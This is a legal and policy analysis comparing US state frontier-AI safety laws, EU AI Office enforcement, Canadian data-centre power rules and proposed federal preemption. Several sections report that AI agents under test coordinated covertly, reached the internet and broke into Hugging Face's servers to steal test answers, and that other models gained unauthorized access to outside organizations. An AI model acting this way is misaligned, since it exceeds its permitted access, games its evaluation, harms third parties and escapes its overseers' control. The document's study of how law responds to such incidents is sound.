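California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, followed up with SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

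New York's legislature had already passed its own version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to replace it with a text close to California's, which Hochul signed in March 2026. Illinois then borrowed from both states' laws (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July.

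| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
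| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot lower it by leaving those stages out. None of the laws mentions distillation, so developers can still use it to stay below the threshold.

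Every frontier developer must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model on release. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety plan. Only large developers face civil penalties for violating these requirements. A company with revenue of $400 million could train a model above the threshold, conceal an incident and face no penalty under any of the three acts.

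### Safety plans that developers write themselves

The safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, describes how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics the plan must cover, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally.

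The developer chooses the commitments in its plan but must then follow them, so a vague plan is legally safer than a precise one. The first public dispute under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's plan required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

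Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The state attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing California's laws. To win a case under the law, the state would have to persuade a judge that its reading of a company's safety plan was better than the company's own.

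### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). They were trying to steal the answers to their test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack.

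At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- theft or alteration of model weights, or other unauthorized access to them, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
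- a model deceiving its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, which rules out the two kinds of incident that require them, and the damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The state might have argued that this exception did not apply because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, but it would still have had to show the higher risk.

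New York and Illinois copied the definition, so neither state's law would have required a report even if it had been in force. The 72-hour deadline is an improvement for an overseer, but it starts only once something qualifies as an incident. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the bill passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

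### Registration, audits and whistleblowers

In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a statement listing its names, offices, main owners and contacts, and keep it current. The statement does not cover the developer's models, its FLOP totals or the data centers it uses. A developer that doesn't file may owe $1,000 a day on top of its unpaid fees. Both states' laws bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current filing. This resembles a license requirement, but neither law lets the state reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

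New York could get more information from developers without a new law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require developers to report the FLOP count and location of each large training run, which no government in the United States now collects. Developers would probably argue that the legislature meant reports on safety practices, not on computing.

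Only Illinois requires an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements and its own plan. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor does not have to decide whether the plan would prevent a catastrophe.

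A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law omits them. Illinois lawmakers clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, and moved the start of audits from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station. Auditors there will have two years less to prepare than under California's draft.

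California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's act. The protection covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed California's protection. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no such protection, although the state's attorney general runs a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development.

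### Who does the work

California uses existing offices to administer its law. Developers send confidential incident reports and risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the Department of Technology advises the legislature on updating the law's definitions. The law charges developers no fee to fund this work. The public will see the number of reported incidents only in annual summaries, which begin in January 2027 and omit company names.

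New York created an office called DIGIT within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. On September 21, 2026, the state announced the office's first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration portal opened on November 10. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, led by Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office's Economic Justice Division, and said that hiring was under way (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers will share DIGIT's costs, and Illinois will charge them in the same way.

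New York has been more willing to act than California, but so far it has appointed lawyers to do the work. The Agreement States can draw on the NRC's expertise, but no federal agency is obliged to help the state AI offices judge whether a developer's tests were adequate.

### Reaching a company that trains elsewhere

Most frontier training happens outside these three states' borders. A state can still regulate a developer if the two have the sufficient connection that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires.

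The simplest basis for a state's authority over a developer is the location of its headquarters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate how they manage their own risks even if every chip they use is in Texas. A company would have to both move its headquarters and stop selling in California to escape the state's authority entirely.

New York and Illinois rely mostly on sales to reach out-of-state developers. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer that trains in Texas and has customers in Buffalo falls under the act, and because it sells everyone the same model, its safety plan has to cover the Texas training too. The Supreme Court took a similar view of sales in 2021, when it let people sue Ford in Montana and Minnesota over accidents there because Ford did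 so much business in both states, even though it had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere.

Harm inside the state is the weakest basis for regulating developers in advance. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone who, acting outside its borders, intentionally causes harm within them. But a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights online and does no business in Illinois does not intend a stranger to use them against a hospital in Chicago. After such an attack, the hospital might find a court willing to hear its claim for damages, but Illinois would struggle to make the developer register beforehand.

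SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a large enough model anywhere, without requiring any of these connections. A court would probably read a limit into the law, but the omission gives opponents something to attack.

### State AI laws and the pork case

A state law that meets the due process test could still violate the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), was about a California ballot measure that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and get nearly all of it from other states, so the measure changed how farmers in Iowa and North Carolina had to build their barns.

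The producers argued that a state may not control business conducted outside its borders, but they did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument as a general rule, because many ordinary state laws affect how people behave elsewhere.

The producers also relied on the older test that weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. They lost that argument five to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Justice Gorsuch and two others thought judges had no way to weigh the cost of pork against a moral objection to cruelty. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. These two and the four dissenters would keep the balancing test, so courts can still apply it to AI laws.

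An opponent of SB 53 would argue that one state's rule about frontier development becomes a national rule, because a farmer can keep a separate herd for California but nobody will train a separate frontier model for each state. The opponent would add that California's pork measure depended on a sale in the state, while SB 53 does not, and that complying with fifty such laws would cost far more than complying with one. A White House official made the political version of this argument to Newsday, saying that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

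California would answer that it treats local and out-of-state developers alike, and that much of the burden falls on its own companies. The law mostly requires written plans and other documents, and the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. The law's benefit is to protect Californians from attacks that could kill them, which is easier for a judge to weigh than the treatment of pigs. A developer can also avoid duplicate work by writing one plan and meeting the shortest deadline everywhere.

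California has the better argument as long as the laws require only plans and reports. That would change if states' requirements conflicted. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and a truck crossing both states could not easily comply with both laws. If New York ordered a developer to delete a model and California ordered it to preserve the same model as evidence, a court would have much more reason to intervene. Another state's order to stop a training run in Ohio would also be far more vulnerable to legal challenge than a demand for a report about it.

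Developers may have a stronger argument under the First Amendment, because these laws require companies to publish statements. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they handle hate speech and other contested categories. A report on whether a model can help build a biological weapon is closer to a factual safety disclosure, which courts usually let states require. A developer's opinion of its own catastrophic risk might fall between these two kinds of report.

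### The Justice Department's challenge

President Trump's December 2025 order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. The order suggested the Commerce Clause and preemption as grounds.

In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over a 2024 state law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to take race and sex into account. In May, before the law had taken effect, Colorado's legislature replaced it with a narrower one, removing most of what the suit challenged.

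That argument does not work against SB 53, which does not concern race or sex and remains in force. The net neutrality cases suggest that preemption is also a weak ground for challenging it without a federal statute. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two actually conflict, but Congress has not yet passed a conflicting law. Members have proposed bills that would override all three state laws.

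### The compute duties that California vetoed

The vetoed SB 1047 would have regulated compute providers as well as developers. It covered anyone who operated a cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP per second, the same size that triggered reports under President Biden's order. When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it was paying and its business purpose;
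- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records, including the internet addresses used to reach the machines, and give them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to promptly shut down the computing the customer was using to train or run models.

The covered models were those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed a way to shut these models down. Penalties for operators started at up to $50,000.

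SB 1047's compute duties would have shown California which customers were renting enough compute for a frontier run, and made sure somebody could stop it. A draft described in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would also have created a state Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications, but the legislature dropped the division before passing the bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but omitted the compute duties.

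The idea of a shutdown requirement has returned since the Hugging Face attack. According to Spangler, Hochul said in September that New York could look into a "kill switch", and Newsom has proposed one. None of the three current laws lets an official stop a training run or a release.

A state could most easily defend duties like SB 1047's in court if it imposed them on data centers within its borders. These duties would be most useful in Texas, Ohio and Virginia because they have the most large sites, but the three states also compete to attract data centers.

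### Copying and what it leaves unsettled

Copying from another state's law saves a legislature work and gives companies a single set of definitions. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers sell in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the same laws as part of an emerging patchwork. The shared definitions support the first view, and the differences in audits, registration and deadlines support the second.

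AI companies have had different reasons for encouraging states to copy one another's laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and argued that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Congress. OpenAI came to support state rules after its own agents attacked another company. According to the commentator Goryachev, its global affairs team called its request to California "reverse federalism", meaning that states lead where there is no federal statute. Both companies already have safety teams, so a rule that requires safety plans costs them little and may cost a smaller rival more. If states adopted a common text, Congress could also use it as a model for a federal law that both companies could accept.

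Because the state laws are worded so similarly, one state's reading of a shared phrase is likely to influence the others. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Snow's statement about the Hugging Face attack may be an early example.

Small differences in wording between the state laws could still matter. New York requires a developer's safety plan to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how it approaches them, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required plans as identical. In California, a developer may choose its own reasonable schedule for sending risk summaries about internal models, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the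 schedule.

Illinois also defines a frontier developer more loosely. California and New York count a company only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP itself. Illinois leaves out that wording, so a startup that lightly adapts another company's very large model might qualify there.

A federal reporting law would also affect the states' rules differently. California and New York may let a developer satisfy their incident rules by following an equivalent federal one, although New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would exempt a developer from its entire act only if the federal law required comparable audits. A federal law without audits could therefore simplify reporting in California and New York but leave Illinois's requirements unchanged.

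Sharing reports between states is harder still. Narayan proposed that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports with other states. New York's act allows this, since DIGIT may send reports to other governmental entities at its discretion. California may send incident reports only to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means its own agencies, so it might not be able to warn New York about a developer. The Illinois list is much the same.

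## How the European Union and other federations divide the work

In the European Union, a central office checks how frontier developers handle safety, a job that three American states have taken on. The EU is not a federation. Its 27 member states can leave, and it has only the powers they have granted it by treaty. It passed the AI Act in 2024 under its power to make common rules for trade among the members, which resembles Congress's power over interstate commerce. The treaties leave member states to choose their energy sources and, for the most part, to decide how their land is used. As a result, the EU supervises AI models, while national and local governments decide where data centers go and how much power they get.

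### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as one of those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of tasks. A system is a product that uses a model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

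Most companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must document them and provide information to the businesses that build on them. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from these duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which is presumed if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

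*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research group CSIS, points out that the EU rules cover risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three of them. The AI Office can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market.

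EU fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU limit also applies to developers that refuse to hand over documents or give access to their models, so a developer cannot count on a smaller fine by withholding evidence of a serious violation.

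Christoph contrasts central enforcement of the AI Act with enforcement of the EU's privacy law by 27 national authorities, some of them short of money and staff. The privacy law normally has the country where a company has its main European office lead the investigation, so Ireland handles many of the largest American technology companies. Central enforcement avoids depending on one small country's budget and willingness to act.

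But oversight at the EU level is short of staff too. The unit that oversees the most powerful models had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The research group Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

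The harder cases came from accidents during testing. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Euractiv reported, although the attack did not meet California's threshold for a report. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission has asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

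It is unclear whether the Act applies to these accidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers the tests, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a model OpenAI had not released. The Commission has a better argument where a released model took part, and Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model was involved. A developer's duty to manage the risks of a model on the European market arguably continues while its own staff test that model. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters probably had planned trials in mind, not an escape.

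The question matters beyond these two companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU can supervise a model closely once it is on sale but has little authority earlier, when its developer knows least about it.

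On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would apply to the European market, so the developer could keep training the model in Texas and selling it in the United States. But it would lose its European customers, which would give it a strong reason to negotiate.

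The Commission's record under the EU's law on online platforms suggests such cases take a long time. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved to the center

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The law made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or another company in its group, and of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

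Under the new division, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT, while Polish authorities supervise a Polish company's hiring tool that runs on an OpenAI model. National authorities also continue to supervise AI systems in products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in courts, as well as systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It must first tell the national authority, which has to help if the company obstructs the inspection, calling the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission, but the judge may not review whether the inspection is needed. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that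 is about €1.4 million a day. The inspection powers were written for AI systems, not for training runs, and most frontier training takes place outside the EU.

The Omnibus also sets out how the two levels work together. A national authority that suspects a violation by a company under central supervision can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will. A rule already in the Act, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers national authorities that cannot get information about the model inside a high-risk system they are investigating. The AI Office must give them the relevant information within 30 days, so the Polish authority would not need its own experts on OpenAI's models. American state offices have no comparable right to a federal agency's information.

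The same law postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products. The EU's main reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Legislators moved work to the center partly to avoid inconsistent supervision, but they did not guarantee the staff to do it. The Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" for the AI Office and leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

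### National control of sites and a European register

Member states have used their control over land and electricity to restrict data centers. In Ireland, where data centers used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, the energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new large data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand. The Netherlands has barred the largest data centers from most of the country. These measures don't regulate how the computers are used.

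The EU does, however, require some data centers to report figures such as energy and water use to a European database each year. The requirement applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed power for computing equipment, according to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*. Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law set a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts.

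The European limit of 500 kilowatts is low enough that a complete list of the sites it covers would include every European data center that could realistically train a frontier model by itself. At about 2.2 kilowatts per chip before cooling, 500 kilowatts would power about 230 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization, those chips would need about 12 weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than two years to reach 10^26.

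The list is incomplete and describes buildings rather than training runs. Many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data in the first round, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round's data. Operators report in May on the previous calendar year, so a run in January can be 16 months old before any sign of it appears in the database. They do not report their customers' names, and they report server capacity on a measure designed for ordinary business machines.

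The public sees even less. After the Commission raised commercial confidentiality over an earlier request, an applicant named Papaevangelou asked it for anonymized figures on individual sites. A safety official inside the Commission might see more, but the law was written to improve energy efficiency. Adding questions about AI chips and large customers would probably need new legislation, much as an American county would struggle to attach such questions to a zoning permit. With that legislation, the database would be a good starting point, since operators already have accounts and must file every year.

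### Canada's limits on power

Canada has no federal AI statute. The government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. A federal AI safety institute, founded in November 2024, studies advanced models but cannot compel developers to cooperate. The provinces control electricity, and three of them now ration it for data centers.

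| Province | Rule | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Québec | Minister must approve new connections, since 2023 | 5 MW or more |
| British Columbia | Companies compete for a fixed supply, since 2026 | 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers every two years |
| Alberta | Grid operator caps new large connections through 2028 | 1,200 MW in total |

Québec used to oblige its public utility, Hydro-Québec, to serve most new industrial customers of up to 50 megawatts. After requests passed 20,000 megawatts, the province let a minister decide which projects to supply, based on the utility's capacity and the projects' economic, social and environmental effects. In November 2023 the minister approved 11 industrial projects totaling 956 megawatts. One of the largest shares went to a battery plant that Northvolt, a Swedish company, never finished, which shows that officials can misjudge the benefits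 of the projects they choose.

British Columbia adopted its system after demand from data centers began to compete with mines, gas plants and other industry. It exempted those traditional industries from the competition and permanently barred new connections for cryptocurrency mining.

Alberta had wanted to attract C$100 billion of data center investment. By June 2025, developers had asked to connect more than 16,000 megawatts, well above the province's record peak demand of about 12,400. The grid operator then set its cap, and two projects took almost all of it, one with 907 megawatts and the other with 230. Alberta still encourages developers that supply their own power, so the cap limits their use of the grid more than it limits construction.

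Québec and British Columbia can turn a data center away when the grid lacks room, which PJM cannot do. Both provinces own their main utilities, and Canada has no federal regulator like FERC to object that a refusal discriminates among customers. The effects of a refusal also fall mostly on the province that makes it, because the provincial grids are less closely connected than those of the states in PJM.

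The limits do little to restrain an individual training run. The 300 megawatts that British Columbia offers for AI could power about 120,000 Rubin chips, which could pass 10^26 FLOP in under two days. Québec's rule covers smaller sites, such as a 5-megawatt one that would need about three months to do the same. But the minister decides on a site before it opens and does not ask afterward which models its customers train.

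A province may learn more about data center hardware by taxing it. Alberta announced in 2025 that it would charge large grid-connected data centers a 2 percent levy on the value of their computer hardware, starting at the end of 2026. To collect it, tax officials need to know what equipment a site holds, which no American state systematically records. Tax secrecy rules would probably prevent officials from sharing this information with a safety regulator unless the legislature allowed it.

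### The five jobs compared

Australia also has no law aimed at frontier training. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mostly on existing laws and a new federal AI safety institute, while the states decide on data center sites.

| Oversight job | United States | European Union | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling where chips go | Federal, for exports | Common rules, national licenses | Federal, for exports | Federal, for exports |
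| Permitting sites and power | Mostly state and local | National and local | Provincial and local | Mostly state and local |
| Knowing who trains what | No general duty to report | Center, for models meant for the EU market | Nobody | Nobody |
| Checking safety practices | Three states; federal testing is voluntary | Center | Federal institute, voluntary | Federal institute, voluntary |
| Stopping a run or release | No law written for it | Center can stop a release in the EU | No law written for it | No law written for it |

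Export control is the most centralized job, but it can also work as it does in the EU, where member states share a common control list and license individual exports themselves. The Netherlands added its own controls on ASML's chipmaking machines in 2023. Leaving these decisions to member states puts heavy pressure on the Dutch government. None of the four jurisdictions tracks every advanced chip after it arrives.

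Decisions about data center sites and electricity supply are local everywhere, even where the central government has taken over most other AI regulation. Central governments influence these decisions through grid rules, funding and land they own.

Only the EU requires developers to notify a government of large models based on the compute used to train them. Developers must give the Commission their name and evidence that the model has crossed the compute threshold, but they do not have to identify the data center. They also do not have to report a model they never intend to offer in Europe, so an American developer could train such a model and use it only for its own research without notifying the Commission.

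The EU checks safety practices centrally, while the three American states check them at the state level. Both cover many of the same companies, and a developer can reuse much of its European paperwork in New York. The main difference is that the AI Office can examine the model itself, while the state offices mostly review the developer's documents.

None of the four has a law written to halt a training run. Governments have more control over the release of models. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The order did not depend on a compute threshold or a state safety law. A European recall would work in much the same way, by closing a market, and neither measure would switch off the chips.

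## Writing the preemption clause

Congress could override most state rules on frontier developers with a one-sentence preemption clause. Since 2025, members of both parties, the White House, and Anthropic have each proposed a version, but none has become law. The proposals differ on which state laws they cover, whether states may set stricter rules, how long preemption lasts, and who enforces the federal rules.

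### Four drafting choices

A clause's coverage can depend on its verb. If Congress overrides state laws "relating to" AI, a court may strike down a law that merely refers to AI. The narrower federal anti-spam law overrides only a state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email. Bullock explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that when a clause's wording falls between these two, courts usually look at what the state law does in practice.

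In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this law preempted California's ban on selling meat from animals too weak to walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. If a federal AI law used similar wording, a state probably could not ban the sale of models that had failed a state audit.

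Congress could set a floor on some subjects and a ceiling on others. For example, it could fix one national form and deadline for incident reports but let states require tougher audits. Developers gain most from uniform paperwork. A stricter audit in one state costs them money but rarely conflicts with another state's requirements.

A clause also needs a start date and, if Congress wants to revisit the subject, an end date. If the clause takes effect before the federal duties do, developers are bound by neither the preempted state rules nor the new federal ones in the meantime. Canada left a similar gap when it moved Alberta's telephone company to federal jurisdiction.

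Congress can preempt a state's AI rules and still let its attorney general enforce the federal ones. It let states sue robocallers under federal law and could do the same for AI. If a single federal agency is responsible for the rules, enforcement depends on that agency's staff and willingness to act.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI. It offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Senate negotiators tried a five-year version, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the whole provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed.

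President Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the order relied on putting pressure on states. Its Justice Department task force joined the suit against Colorado's AI law, which the legislature then replaced. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and to deny those states part of the money in a federal broadband program. Once the list existed, the FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, though the net neutrality cases suggest the agency would need a statute first.

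The order also directed White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. They published a framework on March 20, 2026, and Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws among the framework's seven priorities. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the administration also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. California's SB 53 took effect about three weeks after the order and is still in force.

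The order barred the advisers' draft for Congress from overriding state laws on compute and data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. This exception applies only to the draft, so it does not protect a state from the task force or from losing broadband money. Its scope is also unclear. A state that required data center owners to report large training runs could claim the exception, and the administration could answer that the law really regulates models.

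### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would impose federal duties on large developers, who would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and hire a licensed outside verifier every six months. It would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal model-testing center, ten times what Congress allowed it in 2024.

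In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Development included training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. States could still have enforced general laws and rules on what companies do with a model after release.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock expected that it would almost certainly also displace Texas's ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, California's requirement that developers describe their training data, and Colorado's replacement AI law. It was less clear whether the clause would displace child safety rules for chatbots. Those rules apply to the company offering the chatbot, but sometimes the company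 can comply only by changing how it trains the model.

The three-year preemption would have covered roughly 2027 to 2029, when Bullock expects states to pass stronger laws as the risks become harder to deny. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation. A panel of House Democrats was preparing AI policies to take up if the party won the majority in November.

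### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier provisions and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The new clause, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. It no longer covers "development" as a whole. States keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors, and control of their own purchases. The clause has no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

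This is close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which states lose only the subjects that federal law takes over. The consumer group Public Knowledge criticized the June draft but now backs the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

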